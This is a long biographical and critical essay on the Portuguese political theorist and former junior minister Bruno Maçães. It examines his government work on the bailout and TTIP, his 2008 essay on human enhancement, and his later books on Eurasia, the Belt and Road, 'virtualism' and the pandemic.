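# Bruno Maçães: from political theory and Portuguese government to writing on geopolitics and technology

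## Education, government office and later posts

Bruno Maçães (born 1974) is a Portuguese political theorist, consultant and author. He writes on geopolitics and, increasingly, on the technologies states use to compete for power. From 2013 to 2015 he was Portugal's Secretary of State for European Affairs, a junior post in the foreign ministry. His term covered the last part of the country's bailout and the first year and a half after it. His books include *The Dawn of Eurasia* (2018), on the fading line between Europe and Asia, and *World Builders* (2025), on technology and great-power rivalry. He is a columnist for the British political magazine New Statesman and a senior adviser at Flint Global, a London consultancy.

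### Studies and teaching

Maçães studied law at the University of Lisbon before he turned to political theory. He probably also took a master's degree, which the usual biographies leave out. Portugal's national library lists *Um plano liberal de governo*, by Maçães (2000) ("A Liberal Plan of Government"), a thesis for the Catholic University of Portugal on theory and practice in the American regime. The identification rests on the author's name, which the catalogue gives as Bruno Verdial de Castro Maçães, though the subject also fits his later studies. He received his doctorate in 2007 from Harvard, where he wrote it under Harvey Mansfield, a conservative scholar of Machiavelli, Tocqueville and American government.

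Maçães's official biographies give different dates for the posts he held around the time of his doctorate. The commonly cited chronology, usually credited to the Portuguese government's archived CV, lists him as professor of international political economy at Yonsei University in Seoul from 2006 to 2007, then at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think-tank in Washington, in 2008. *Bruno Maçães*, a profile from Carnegie Europe, the Brussels think-tank he joined after leaving office, also gives 2008 for the American Enterprise Institute but no year for Yonsei. The CV in *Bruno Macaes*, published by the Austrian conference European Forum Alpbach while he was in government, reverses the order, placing him in Washington in 2007 and in Seoul in 2007–2008.

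Either order is possible. If the first is right, he started teaching in Seoul before he had his doctorate, which is common enough. Two of the three versions agree on 2008 for Washington, but such profiles usually start from text that the subject supplies, so both may have copied the same document. His first essay on technology, published in spring 2008 in The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, does not help much either. Its theme, human enhancement, matches the work on the politics of biotechnology that Carnegie Europe says he did at the American Enterprise Institute, but he could have written it there that winter or brought it with him from the year before. Only the institute's or the university's own records could settle the order.

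Maçães taught from 2008 to 2011 at the European College of Liberal Arts, a small college in Berlin now called Bard College Berlin. According to the Alpbach CV, he also launched the college "together with a small number of people", but Carnegie Europe mentions only his teaching.

### The office and the bailout

In June 2011 Maçães became an adviser to Pedro Passos Coelho, the new centre-right prime minister. He stayed until March 2013 and entered the government that July. (What he did in the four months between, the published chronologies leave blank.)

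Passos Coelho had inherited a bailout agreed in May 2011, when Portugal could no longer afford the rates investors charged to lend to it. The European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend it €78 billion. Before each instalment, officials from the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF, together known as the troika, checked whether Portugal had carried out the agreed spending cuts, tax rises, privatisations and changes to labour law. Passos Coelho embraced the programme and spoke of going beyond what the troika asked.

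As a Portuguese secretary of state, Maçães worked under a minister, so the title "Europe minister", which English-language biographies often give him, overstates his rank. The Government of Portugal's *State and Foreign Affairs* page lists European affairs as one of three secretary of state posts in the foreign ministry today. Much of his job was putting Portugal's case to other European governments. In January 2014 he met his German counterpart, Michael Roth, in Berlin. According to the German Foreign Office's *Secretary of State Maçães visits Minister of State Roth in Berlin* (2014), they put youth unemployment at the top of the European agenda, and the German ministry credited Portugal's reforms and budget cuts with strengthening the whole eurozone. Maçães spoke of "a difficult period" and pointed to returning growth and employment. The loans ended on schedule that May, but in March 2015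 the IMF was still recommending radical reform of the Portuguese state, public salaries and pensions, as the Macau Daily Times reported in *Portugal* (2015).

Two months before the Berlin visit, the Greek daily Kathimerini had used the word "German" in the headline of an article about him. The label was unflattering in Greece, which was then under a much harsher bailout of its own. It meant that a politician from a debtor country had adopted the creditors' view that indebted states had to recover through cuts and reforms. The label had some basis. He served in a Portuguese government that defended the country's bailout programme on its merits, and one of his two publications of 2013 was titled "What Are Structural Reforms?", using the creditors' term for changes to labour markets, pensions and public administration. In his defence, he and Roth also agreed in Berlin that Europe had to strengthen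 social cohesion and promote jobs, though such statements in a press release commit politicians to little. His dispute with Germany over trade later in 2014 is better evidence that he did not simply follow the German government.

His other 2013 paper, for the German Marshall Fund, was "Banking union, fiscal union: two paths for Europe". A banking union gives a currency area common bank supervision and a common way of closing failed banks, while a fiscal union pools some taxing, spending or borrowing. Maçães later put forward several proposals for reforming the eurozone, and Eurointelligence, economic commentator Wolfgang Münchau's news service, responded under the headline "Bruno Maçães reinvents the wheel".

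That objection concerns only their novelty, and it would also have applied to nearly everyone in the debate. At a seminar in April 2015, where the Portuguese finance ministry gathered contributions for the country's position on monetary union, the governor of the Bank of Portugal proposed a European fiscal council to watch over budgets and a European Monetary Fund to manage crises (Government of Portugal, 2015). Economists had been arguing over such a fund since 2010. The hard part was getting governments to agree to any of it, and a junior minister from a debtor state had little power to secure their agreement.

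### Trade, energy and Ukraine

Maçães put more of his public effort into the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a trade agreement that the European Union and the United States began to negotiate in July 2013. The bitterest dispute concerned investor-state dispute settlement, or ISDS. Under an ISDS clause, a foreign company that believes a government has damaged its investment can take that government to a private tribunal and skip the national courts. Critics feared that companies would use the tribunals against ordinary laws. Their standard example was the tobacco company Philip Morris, which was then suing Uruguay over health warnings that had to cover 80% of a cigarette packet. (Uruguay won in 2016.)

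Germany had promoted investment treaties for decades, but in March 2014 it announced that it wanted ISDS kept out of TTIP. Its junior economy minister, Brigitte Zypries, told parliament that American investors already had enough protection in Europe's national courts. The trade lawyers Stoel, Burgstaller and Jacobson (2014) called this a stark reversal in *Germany Reverses its Support for Investor-State Dispute Settlement*. Lorz treated the German position as a paradox in *Germany, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership and investment-dispute settlement*.

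Maçães called Germany's position on investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS) hypocritical. Speaking in London in November 2014, he said he was "surprised when some countries that invented ISDS consider it to be evil", IBTimes UK reported. He argued that Germany told the Americans to trust the courts of EU member states, yet kept investment treaties with 14 of those states so that German companies could avoid their courts. He added that the 14 treaties were "completely against EU law".

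The historical part of the charge is slightly inaccurate. IBTimes UK traces the first ISDS clause to a 1959 treaty between Germany and Pakistan. That was the first bilateral investment treaty, but it allowed arbitration only between the two states; clauses for investors came about a decade later. Germany also had a reasonable answer on Pakistan and similar countries, since investors may need a tribunal where courts are weak, and neither side thought American or German courts were weak. That answer fails for treaties between EU member states, where Maçães's criticism was well founded. The EU's Court of Justice held in the 2018 Achmea case that an investor-arbitration clause in a treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia was incompatible with EU law.

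None of this shows that TTIP needed ISDS, and the public sided with his opponents on that question. A European Commission consultation drew about 150,000 responses. Jude Kirton-Darling, a Labour member of the European Parliament, complained that the talks lacked transparency. Maçães partly agreed, saying that EU governments should have published the negotiators' mandate at once. In October he had signed a letter from 14 European ministers asking for ISDS to be put back into the negotiations, but he presented TTIP as the chance to rewrite it so that it would forbid only rules that discriminated against foreigners and would leave a country free to raise its minimum wage.

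He also had a national interest to defend, and said in London that Portuguese footwear exports to the United States could grow by 500% in a single year. That figure looks like salesmanship. A Bertelsmann Stiftung study had estimated that Portuguese exports to the United States as a whole would grow by about 90%, which was already optimistic. Neither forecast can be tested, because the talks stalled in 2016 and never produced an agreement.

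The energy pact was his most specific proposal. On 22 April 2014, a month after Russia annexed Crimea, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that Europe and the United States should take energy out of the slow trade talks and sign a separate charter on it within months. In the extracts in Roll Call's *‘Send Message to Putin With Trans-Atlantic Energy Pact’* (2014), he argued that Americans had plenty of cheap oil and gas but could not freely export them, while Europeans paid much more. A common market would lower European prices and give American producers a better return. He also made a security case for the pact, with Ukraine as the reason to act quickly.

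That spring a Lisbon institute published a set of short articles by Maçães, Plácido dos Santos and Brattberg (2014) in *TTIP Review*. "Trade is Foreign Policy", the article by Maçães, divided the pact into three chapters. Under one, the United States would lift its restrictions on energy exports, which he thought held down domestic prices and so discouraged investment and, over time, production. Under another, both sides would pay for new infrastructure, and under the third they would bring their environmental and state-aid rules closer together. He also argued more generally that a country imposing sanctions has to find new suppliers and customers, and that a transatlantic free trade area would have those supply chains in place before a crisis.

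In the same issue, Gustavo Plácido dos Santos wrote that the European Union imported 80% of its oil and 60% of its gas, and that a third of its fuel imports came from Russia. He thought African and American gas might be able to replace the Russian supply by 2020.

The proposal's weak point appears in Maçães's own second chapter, where he wrote that a transatlantic energy market would remain "a pipedream" without new infrastructure. Gas terminals take years to build, so even if governments had signed a charter within months, little gas could have moved under it in 2014. The "quick impact" he promised would have come mainly from the signal to Moscow. The proposal's assessment of Europe's position has held up well. Congress ended the ban on crude oil exports in December 2015, for its own reasons. Europe kept buying Russian gas, and in March 2022, weeks after the full invasion of Ukraine, Bruegel's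 *How to wean Europe off Russian gas as swiftly as possible* (2022) again called for a transatlantic pact.

Maçães also went to Mariupol, the Ukrainian port close to the front line, while it was under attack. He probably went in spring 2015, because Ukraine Today released an interview about his impressions of the trip on 28 April 2015 and was unlikely to have waited months to ask him. Some accounts date the visit to 2014, which remains possible, and call him the first Western politician to go there. That claim is harder to test because it depends on who counts as a Western politician and on which month he went. The visit could only be a gesture of support, since Portugal had no military part in the war.

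He left office in November 2015, when parliament brought down Passos Coelho's second, very short-lived government. Spain and Romania decorated him for his work.

### Think-tanks, columns and consultancy

His first new post was at Carnegie Europe, the Brussels branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His title there differs between biographies. Some describe him as a senior fellow, and Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Bruno Maçães* describes him as a research fellow. Carnegie Europe lists him as a former nonresident associate, a looser affiliation than either, and its record should take precedence because it was the employer.

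By 2018 he was a senior adviser at Flint Global and a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think-tank in Washington, according to the World Economic Forum's *Bruno Maçães*. The Lowy Institute's *Bruno Maçães* lists the Hudson post alongside a senior fellowship at Renmin University, a state university in Beijing. The combination is unusual because most of Hudson's scholars take a hard line on China. He held both posts around the time he was writing about the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure and investment abroad.

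Around 2019, the Martens Centre's *Bruno Maçães* listed him as a senior research associate at the centre, which is the think-tank of the European People's Party, the alliance of Europe's centre-right parties. Project Syndicate's *Bruno Maçães* still gave him that title in 2022 but no longer mentioned Hudson, so he had probably left Hudson by then. He is also a member of the European Council on Foreign Relations, but this is not a research job, as the council is a large body of politicians, officials and writers.

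His journalism began before he left government and continued through all of these posts. While he was finishing *The Dawn of Eurasia*, Carnegie Europe listed the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, Politico, the Guardian and Wired among his outlets, and digital policy was already one of his subjects. The Financial Times printed his "We are all Eurasian now" on 25 November 2015, the month he left office. The biographies do not give start or end dates for his writing for Politico's European edition. By the winter of 2022 he was a columnist for the New Statesman, and by 2024 he was also reporting for it from abroad, according to *Bruno Maçães*, a programme note from the Kyiv festival Book Arsenal.

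In 2026 he remains a New Statesman columnist and a member of the European Council on Foreign Relations, and he sits on the advisory council of the Brussels Institute for Geopolitics. Biographies recent enough to mention *World Builders*, including New Lines Institute's *Bruno Maçães*, still list him at Flint Global.

Maçães is paid to advise companies on geopolitics and technology, and he also writes about both for the public. He is open about the consulting. An early profile, the World Economic Forum's second *Bruno Maçães*, described the consultancy as advice on "international political and regulatory issues". By 2021, the Jaipur Literature Festival's *Bruno Maçães(2021)* described it as advice on "geopolitics and technology" for "some of the world's leading companies". His speaker's biography listed both roles when he gave *Why Only Virtual Money is Real Money*, a talk at a conference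 of Ethereum developers, in October 2022.

The biographies do not name his corporate clients, so readers of his columns on chips, digital money or artificial intelligence cannot tell whether a client has a stake in the subject. There is no evidence that a client has ever shaped what he wrote, and he was interested in technology a decade before he joined Flint.

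## First writing on technology, 2007–2008

Maçães wrote about technology ten years before his first book on geopolitics came out. His 2008 essay was about human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or devices to improve healthy people's abilities. He had previously written a dissertation on adventure.

### The dissertation on adventure

Harvey Mansfield mentioned in *Harvey Mansfield III* (2015), his third interview for the series Conversations with Bill Kristol, that his student Maçães had written his dissertation on modern "adventurousness". Maçães explained the argument in *Bruno Maçães on the Spirit of Adventure* (2018), an episode of the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler. He had tried to show that liberalism is compatible with adventure and even promotes it, which required him to rethink the ideas of right and law. By 2018 he no longer believed this and thought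 anyone looking for adventure had to go outside liberalism. Neither man gives the dissertation's formal title.

Maçães used "adventure" to mean openness to the unexpected, and in particular the suspicion that one may be missing a completely different way of living. In the interview he faulted John Rawls, the American philosopher of liberalism, for "too much control". In Rawls's theory people choose their values and then organise their lives to reach them, though they can revise their plans. Maçães admitted that he had not read Rawls for at least ten years. He also named technology as one of the areas where adventure now mattered most.

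Mansfield brought up the dissertation while criticising what he calls rational control. In 2015 he described this as the idea behind progress, that people live much better by reason than by custom, tradition or authority. He objected that in practice it hands power to scientists and to those who claim to speak for science. He saw adventure as the other side of modern life, visible in the entrepreneur who prefers risk. He gave a narrower definition in *Harvey Mansfield on Rational Control and Liberalism* (2026), a later interview in the same series, about his book *The Rise and Fall of Rational Control*. There he used the term to mean getting people to do something reasonable without addressing their reason. A speed bump, for example, makes drivers slow down without persuading them that they should.

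Neither man connects this idea to the 2008 essay, although a steroid also changes what an athlete does without going through his judgement. Maçães told Cowen that Mansfield had affected his thinking on politics "very much", first through his books, which Maçães read "religiously" in his mid-twenties, and then in person. That is good evidence that Mansfield influenced his politics, but not that he influenced the essay, which never mentions Mansfield and treats control over events as the whole point of technology.

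### Enhancement as a change of activity

In 2008 The New Atlantis published *Technology and Authenticity* under the name Bruno Macaes, without accents. According to the author's note, he completed the research and writing at the American Enterprise Institute. In February 2008 he presented a longer version at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was a prominent defender of human enhancement.

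The debate Maçães joined was already familiar. In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, had warned in *Beyond Therapy* that biological aids make people's improvements harder for them to understand. The philosopher Michael Sandel had argued that hitting seventy home runs on steroids is a lesser achievement than hitting seventy through training and effort. Maçães agreed with both but did not make the usual complaint that steroids are unfair, because he thought them no more unfair than unequal native ability.

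Maçães objects that steroids change where an athlete's results come from. They stimulate protein synthesis and let the athlete train harder without muscle breakdown, so a home run is now partly explained by what happened in a clinic. The athlete achieves more, but Maçães concludes that the drug has redefined the performance without enhancing it.

That conclusion goes further than his description of the drug supports. If steroids work partly by making harder training possible, the athlete still has to do the training and then hit the ball. Coaches and nutritionists also do their work away from the field, and nobody thinks they have turned baseball into a different game.

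Maçães also argues that a runner has to run to learn how fast he can go, much as someone has to work on a mathematical problem to solve it, and that in both cases the effort reveals a fact. Once any drug is allowed, he says, the answer depends on how fast people want to run, because they will keep improving until they stop trying to. This seems too hasty. Drugs have limits, as training does, and a runner on a given dose still has to run to find out his speed. If only one runner dopes, his time is hard to compare with the others'. Giving everyone the same drug would make their times largely comparable again, even if it were wrong for other reasons.

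The essay mentions computers only in passing. Maçães borrows a question from the bioethicist Dan Brock: if a computer defeats the world chess champion, may the engineer who implemented its code claim to have beaten him? "Why not, after all?" Maçães writes, and he takes the case to show a loss of objectivity. But nobody doubts who won such a game, only who deserves the credit, which is a smaller problem. The only other mention of computers is in a line from the critic Neil Postman, who lists them with aeroplanes and antibiotics as things that plainly work.

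### Authentic action

Maçães calls an action authentic when what the agent is doing coincides with what is actually happening, so that no part of the event falls outside the action. In ordinary speech, an authentic act is one that expresses who a person really is. He describes authenticity in his sense as the equivalent, in the sphere of action, of objectivity in science. The agent checks an action by looking at it as an outsider would, and if he no longer recognises it, something about it is false. Maçães wants an action to coincide with itself, "as the movements of an athlete do", whereas moral philosophers have traditionally asked whether it could extend to every agent.

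He explains the idea with the example of a newspaper reporter. At an ordinary competition, the reporter writes that the athletes ran and jumped, which is also what they think they did. If one of them has a newly invented ability, the reporter has to cover the technology, including who developed it and whether it worked, and the athlete is no longer at the centre of the story. Maçães fears that this would spread well beyond sport. Someone impressed by a man whose superhuman memory came from a brain implant would just not know how such things are done, and in a world full of such cases people would live in "a new age of superstition".

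He also applies the idea at length to abortion. One side of the debate describes a biological event and the other a personal choice, and he thinks neither describes abortion adequately. He argues that a woman can want the abortion itself when her life or her family's subsistence is in danger. A general right to abortion is harder to justify on his terms, because no woman becomes pregnant in order to have an abortion, so the act is both chosen and unwanted. But nobody falls ill in order to have an operation either, and Maçães treats the fight against disease as technology at its best. Every abortion also happens in particular circumstances, so he needs a way to tell which circumstances make the act fully willed, and his two examples do not supply one.

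Natural talent is a more serious difficulty. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta won seven Olympic medals in the 1960s with an inherited mutation that gave him an unusually high number of red blood cells. He had not chosen it or trained for it, and scientists identified it only decades later. A reporter who knew about the mutation would have had to mention it to explain his wins.

Maçães answers cases like this by arguing that natural capacities set hard limits, but that training, equipment and medical support can bring them under a person's control, whereas a drug acts from outside and works even on an athlete who does not know he is taking it. Yet Mäntyranta's mutation also worked without his knowledge. Maçães could reply that the mutation was at least Mäntyranta's own, but then he would be relying on a question he had set aside as nearly a cliché, whether abilities beyond our biological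 endowment are less ours. He does concede that enhancement would make native abilities suspect, because spectators would always wonder whether something out of sight had settled the result. But something out of sight often settles the result when athletes rely on talent, so his objection applies to unchosen talent too.

### Power over events and power over oneself

These arguments rest on a view of what technology is for. Maçães argues that science has shown much of what people believe about their own actions to be illusion, but has put nothing in its place. Technology addresses this by changing the situation in which people act. His main example is disease. A man may feel healthy and happy while a disease is already killing him, so what he is doing bears little relation to what is happening to him. In the past, any sea voyage could be the start of a fatal illness without the traveller knowing.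 Technology has made most diseases improbable in much of the world, so what people do now corresponds more closely to what happens to them.

Maçães argues that enhancement turns this power on people themselves. Those who redesign themselves to suit their desires gain no power over the world, because they have arranged things so that their actions can return only what they put in. In 1934 the historian Lewis Mumford predicted, and welcomed, a "biotechnic period" in which machines would serve the needs of life. Maçães considers it a step back towards the world before technology, when people took their own wishes as the measure of things.

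Maçães gives the example of two happy men. The first has learned to master his circumstances, so things are going his way and he is happy. The second feels just as happy because he has taken a powerful mood brightener, and he would stay happy whatever happened. In Maçães's view, the first man represents the original inspiration of modern technology, while the second has turned away from the world.

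Most readers will prefer the first life, but the example depends heavily on the strength of the drug, which Maçães has remove all the second man's concern for events. A milder drug that got a timid man out of the house and looking for work would give him more power over events than before, and the essay has no good argument against it. The first man's case is just as extreme. Nothing happens that he could really wish were different, and he knows this because he caused it all himself, which can be true of very few lives.

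The distinction between outward and inward power also fails in medicine. A vaccine is an enhancement on the usual definition, because it changes a healthy person's body and raises its resistance above what it was, but its purpose is to defeat a disease. Death is even harder for Maçães to classify. He lists it with birth, love and disease among the most important events that people do not plan, and he describes technology as the project of removing that limit on human effort. Much longer lives should then count as a triumph, but he includes life extension in his opening list of enhancements and warns that if death can be conquered, people will be alone, "not in the world but without it". His reason is that death proves that something exists beyond ourselves, but disease proves this too, and he welcomes its elimination.

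### The test for regulation

Maçães draws a working principle for regulators from this account. They should ask whether a technology gives people more power over events or makes them more passive before events they cannot control. Steroids fail this test because the athlete is not really in charge of his feats. Corrective eye surgery for a professional golfer passes because it lets him notice details as small as single blades of grass, which only a top golfer can interpret and use. Any improvement then comes from the golfer's own abilities, so Maçães is willing to call the surgery "a genuine enhancement".

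These two cases are hard to distinguish. Both the eye surgeon and the steroid doctor alter the body away from the competition, and only a skilled player gets much out of either. They do differ somewhat, since better eyesight gives the golfer information he has to act on, while the steroid supplies part of the force. But a stimulant that sharpens concentration is like the surgery, because only a good mathematician can do much with an extra hour of clear thinking. Maçães should therefore approve of it, but elsewhere in the essay he cites scientists who take drugs to boost their brain power as a sign that "no one is in charge".

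The test is easier to apply when someone else controls the drug. East German sports officials gave steroids to young athletes and often told them the pills were vitamins. The athletes were passive in Maçães's sense, and his principle explains why this would have been wrong even if every competitor had taken the same dose. An adult who knowingly takes steroids after studying their effects is much closer to the golfer.

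Maçães did not trust democracy to apply the principle. He argued that democratic politics tends to leave people free to pursue whatever desires have mainstream appeal, and that in enhancement those desires are the danger. He also thought that political agreement depends on hard facts everyone can accept, and that these would become scarcer as people remade the world to fit their own perspectives. He therefore wanted technology to be defended politically against "our powerful desire to deceive and be deceived". He held that people who want to be politically free are not free to delude themselves.

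The first of these claims is doubtful, because elected governments often ban popular drugs. The US Congress, for example, put anabolic steroids under federal drug controls in 1990. The second shows why shared facts matter to a democracy, but it doesn't follow that another kind of government would protect them better. Maçães still wants "a careful practice of regulation", and he calls regulation a political technology because it increases control over events. He does not say who should regulate if voters are likely to choose the wrong things.

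## How technology entered his work on geopolitics, 2015–2024

After the 2008 essay on enhancement, Maçães returned to technology gradually. The four books he published between 2018 and 2021 are about Eurasia, China, the United States and the pandemic. In the first, he treats technology mainly as an area where Asia had caught up with Europe, but by the last he treats it as the means by which states survive.

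### Eurasia and the Belt and Road

In *The Dawn of Eurasia* (2018), Maçães argues that the old division between Europe and Asia has dissolved. The title of his November 2015 Financial Times essay, "We are all Eurasian now", had already summed up this idea. According to its publisher, Penguin, the book mixes history and diplomacy with reports from a six-month overland journey between the two continents.

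Its central idea is integration without convergence. Maçães told Internationale Politik (2018), a German foreign-policy journal, that other countries had caught up with the West without becoming like it. Western governments had assumed that trade and growing wealth would make these countries more Western. He had argued similarly in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2016). The Qing, Mughal and Holy Roman empires disagreed about religion, commerce and hierarchy, but this mattered little because they had little contact with one another. Globalisation has since forced such societies to share one world, and they disagree about how it should work. He proposed calling the century Eurasian because neither Asia nor the West would dominate it.

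China is his main example. The Aspen Institute Central Europe article *The Dawn of Eurasia*, which shares its title with his book, compares China with Turkey under Kemal Atatürk, who built a European-style state to resist European power. China has gone further, since it is now active inside Europe and its infrastructure programme divides countries there from one another.

Maçães treated technology as a measure of power. In Berlin Policy Journal, he said Europeans could no longer believe that they alone had mastered modern technology, citing China as proof. In the Hudson Institute's *Never Mind Brexit or Even Europe the Future Is Eurasian*, he expected Germany and China to clash over who would lead the next industrial revolution. He advised Britain to work with Japan on robotics, artificial intelligence and self-driving vehicles.

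A reviewer for Russia Matters found the thesis compelling but thought it risked playing down the role of the United States. That is a large omission, because American forces protected allies at both ends of the supercontinent. Maçães discussed the American role in the South China Morning Post in September 2018, though not in reply to the review. He argued that the United States could stay relevant by using its position as an outsider and securing control over the connections across Eurasia. He thus answered part of the objection, but also conceded that a country outside Eurasia might control its most important links.

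*Belt and Road* (2018) is about China's attempt to build such links. Maçães reads the programme as the first transnational industrial policy. In an ordinary industrial policy, a government uses loans, subsidies and its own purchases to build up industries at home. That works less well when production is spread over many countries, because the government cannot tell foreign suppliers what to make. In a value chain, the series of steps from raw material to finished product, the firms that do the design and make the key components usually keep most of the profit. If China pays for another country's ports, power stations and industrial parks, it gains influence over which steps that country takes on, and can keep the more profitable ones for itself.

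Pakistan is one of the book's cases. In 2017 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published a leaked plan for the Chinese-funded corridor through the country. Among many other things, the plan called for Pakistan to supply cheap raw materials to garment factories in Xinjiang, in western China.

Technical standards give China a more lasting hold than ports do, because a government can take back a port much more easily than it can replace a standard on which all its equipment depends. A railway built to Chinese specifications needs compatible trains, signals and spare parts, and engineers who know the system, so the first contract makes the next one more likely. Chinese firms that own patents in a telecoms standard can also collect fees from competitors that use it.

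The main weakness of this reading is that it assumes so much coordination. In 2019 the political scientists Lee Jones and Jinghan Zeng argued against grand-strategy readings in general, describing the Belt and Road as a loose label under which Chinese provinces, ministries and state companies competed for money. Pakistan offers some support for their view, since its industrial zones have developed far more slowly than its new power stations. The objection is weaker against the argument about standards, because a standard ties a country to its suppliers even if nobody in Beijing planned it.

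### Virtualism

In *History Has Begun* (2020), Maçães argues that the United States is leaving European liberalism behind and developing its own civilisation, whose organising idea he calls virtualism. He explained the problem virtualism is supposed to solve in a 2020 podcast for City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think-tank. A liberal society wants people to try different ways of life, but some of these, such as theocracy, would abolish liberal society if pursued fully. Yet if the state stops people from going that far, they are free to be religious only in a diluted way.

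His solution is to let people try everything, in a form that feels real but never becomes binding. Under this "principle of unreality," as he calls it in the book, people may pursue their own idea of happiness as long as they do not impose it on others as something real. The experience must therefore be immersive, though it does not require a headset. People must also be able to leave it, and outsiders must not have to live by it.

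Maçães's favourite example is *Westworld*, the television series about a theme park where guests live out adventures among lifelike androids. He also uses the Old Order Amish, whom American law allows to live and raise children largely by their own rules, provided that members can leave. That right can be hard to use in practice. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents in Wisconsin take their children out of school after the eighth grade, and someone who leaves the community at eighteen with only eight years of schooling is poorly prepared for life outside it.

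Virtualism differs from lying because a lie usually stops working once the listener sees through it, whereas people can enjoy a film or game they know is fiction. It differs from propaganda in what the fiction does. According to a *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong, Maçães thinks that fiction masks reality in Russia but replaces it in America. Both distinctions depend on what the audience believes. A supporter who treats a politician's story as a thrilling game is inside a virtual world, but one who thinks the story is true has been deceived.

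Maçães goes further and says that Nazism and Soviet communism were dangerous because they subjected people to reality, biological in one case and historical in the other. People were quoting Hannah Arendt, the theorist of totalitarianism, as saying that both movements were about fiction. He was not sure she had said so, but thought she was wrong if she had. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Limits of Fiction and the Return of Reality* (2020) quotes Arendt describing totalitarian movements as inventing "a lying world of consistency" before they take power, and adds that their leaders then use terror to make the fiction real. Arendt's account is better, since Nazi race theory and the supposed laws of history were both false. Maçães's principle doesn't depend on his own account, because it forbids imposing a story by force whether or not the people imposing it believe it.

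In the book, television and then the internet supply the stories, while surveillance keeps danger out. Law & Liberty's *Can Political Fantasy Remake America?* notes that Maçães treats Watergate as an early political soap opera. In The Pull Request's *American magical realism*, an interview about the book, he compared the intelligence agencies set up after Pearl Harbor, and the digital surveillance after September 11, to the outer perimeter of a theme park.

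This nearly reverses his position in 2008, when he wanted to defend technology against people's desire to be deceived. It also fits poorly with his account of adventure on Conversations with Tyler two years earlier. He had described adventure as requiring people to give up some choice and control, but a visitor who can switch off the adventure keeps both.

Malloy Owen raised the most important objection in *The House Always Wins* (2021), which points out that somebody has to build a virtual world, and whoever does writes its rules and influences everything people do inside it. Owen's examples include Kashgar, where the Chinese government demolished most of the old Uyghur city and built a version for tourists. This preserved the look of the culture but gave officials control over what it meant.

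Charles T. Rubin took this further in The New Atlantis' *Virtual Reality Reboots History* (2024). He argued that if some people spent most of their lives in virtual worlds, they would depend completely on others to run the servers, the electricity and the food supply. He also found *Westworld* an odd advertisement, since the androids end up massacring the guests. He doubted that a life could have much meaning if the person living it could restart it whenever it went badly.

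Maçães had partly anticipated this in his "Manifesto of Virtualism" (2021), which Rubin quotes. He argues there that the state must enforce everyone's right to enter and leave, and that there must be a "kill switch" in case things get too real. These safeguards would help against an abusive operator. But a state that can shut down other people's worlds has to stand outside all of them and know what is really going on, so at least one institution would still have to care about facts.

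Two responses to the book also question whether Americans live this way. A comment under the LessWrong *Book Review* calls the book's support "purely anecdotal". American Affairs' *Presidential Apprentice*, a friendly review, objects that the voters who decided the 2020 election, in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, judged Donald Trump by results. It says they were unhappy with the economy, the closures and the unrest, and replaced him with Joe Biden, who avoided television.

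### The Capitol riot and GameStop

In late December 2020, Maçães told The Intercept that Trump was the "virtual equivalent" of a dictator and that people had suffered under him, but within "well understood limits" (*Biden's Win Trades One Political Fantasy for Another*, 2020). Eleven days later, a crowd broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Trump's defeat.

Maçães responded the next day with *The Roleplaying Coup*, published in City Journal. He argued that nobody could seize power by sending people in costume into the Senate chamber. Some of the crowd wore clothes printed with "Civil War" and the date, and by evening some were drinking cocktails in a hotel lobby. He called it roleplaying, something more dangerous than theatre, and acknowledged that five people had died. He thought the political system had worked because it pushed back each time Trump tried to make his story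 real for everyone else.

He was right that the man in the horned helmet was not about to govern the country. By his own definition, though, the riot was a failure of virtualism, because the crowd wanted to impose its story on everyone, and the police officers it attacked had not agreed to take part and could not leave. Later evidence also showed more planning than the photographs suggested. Trump's allies had prepared false slates of electors, and juries convicted leaders of two armed or violent groups, the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys, of seditious conspiracy. The man in the helmet was sentenced to 41 months in prison. In January 2025 Trump, who was president again, pardoned those still in prison or commuted their sentences.

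Maçães could answer that virtualism describes what institutions should do, and that they did it in January 2021. He admitted in the essay that a political theory of virtualism "still waits to be developed". But if the theory treats as successes both a harmless fantasy and a violent one that the police stop, it is hard to see what would count against it.

He found his second case in finance. Hedge funds had bet against GameStop, a struggling chain of video-game shops, by borrowing its shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. In January 2021 traders on Reddit worked together to push the price up by buying shares and options, which forced funds to buy shares back at a loss. Melvin Capital reportedly lost 53% of its investments that month. In *GameStop and the Truth Wars*, published in City Journal on 1 February, Maçães concluded that "virtualism has won". He described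 two groups fighting to redesign the same simulated landscape. Short sellers had always been able to push a price down by selling, and now a crowd had learned to push one up.

That October, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported that short sellers had accounted for only a small part of the buying. They found no evidence of the other mechanism Maçães described, in which dealers who had sold options had to keep buying shares to protect themselves. They concluded that enthusiasm for the stock had kept the price high. These findings correct his account of the mechanics but support his larger point, since belief then explains even more of the price.

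The case still fits virtualism badly, because its consequences were real. Melvin could not escape its losses. Robinhood, the app many of the traders used, stopped them from buying more shares after a clearing house asked it for a $3 billion deposit, later reduced to $700 million. GameStop raised about $1.7 billion that spring by selling new shares. Maçães had really described a struggle over who could change the conditions in which others had to act, which is much closer to his later work on states.

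### The pandemic and the climate

*Geopolitics for the End Time* (2021) applies a similar idea to nature. States usually treat other states as their main threat. Hurst, the publisher, describes the book as examining what happens when the environment becomes the greater danger and states compete in something like a state of nature. Maçães argues that states have to remake that environment, and that those that do it best will gain power over the rest.

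His main example is Covid-19. According to the New Statesman's review (2021), he treats it as a test that every political system faced at once. China locked down whole cities, while Britain and the United States reacted late. Authoritarian states and competitive companies then both produced vaccines quickly. Technology lets a society act on the threat instead of merely enduring it.

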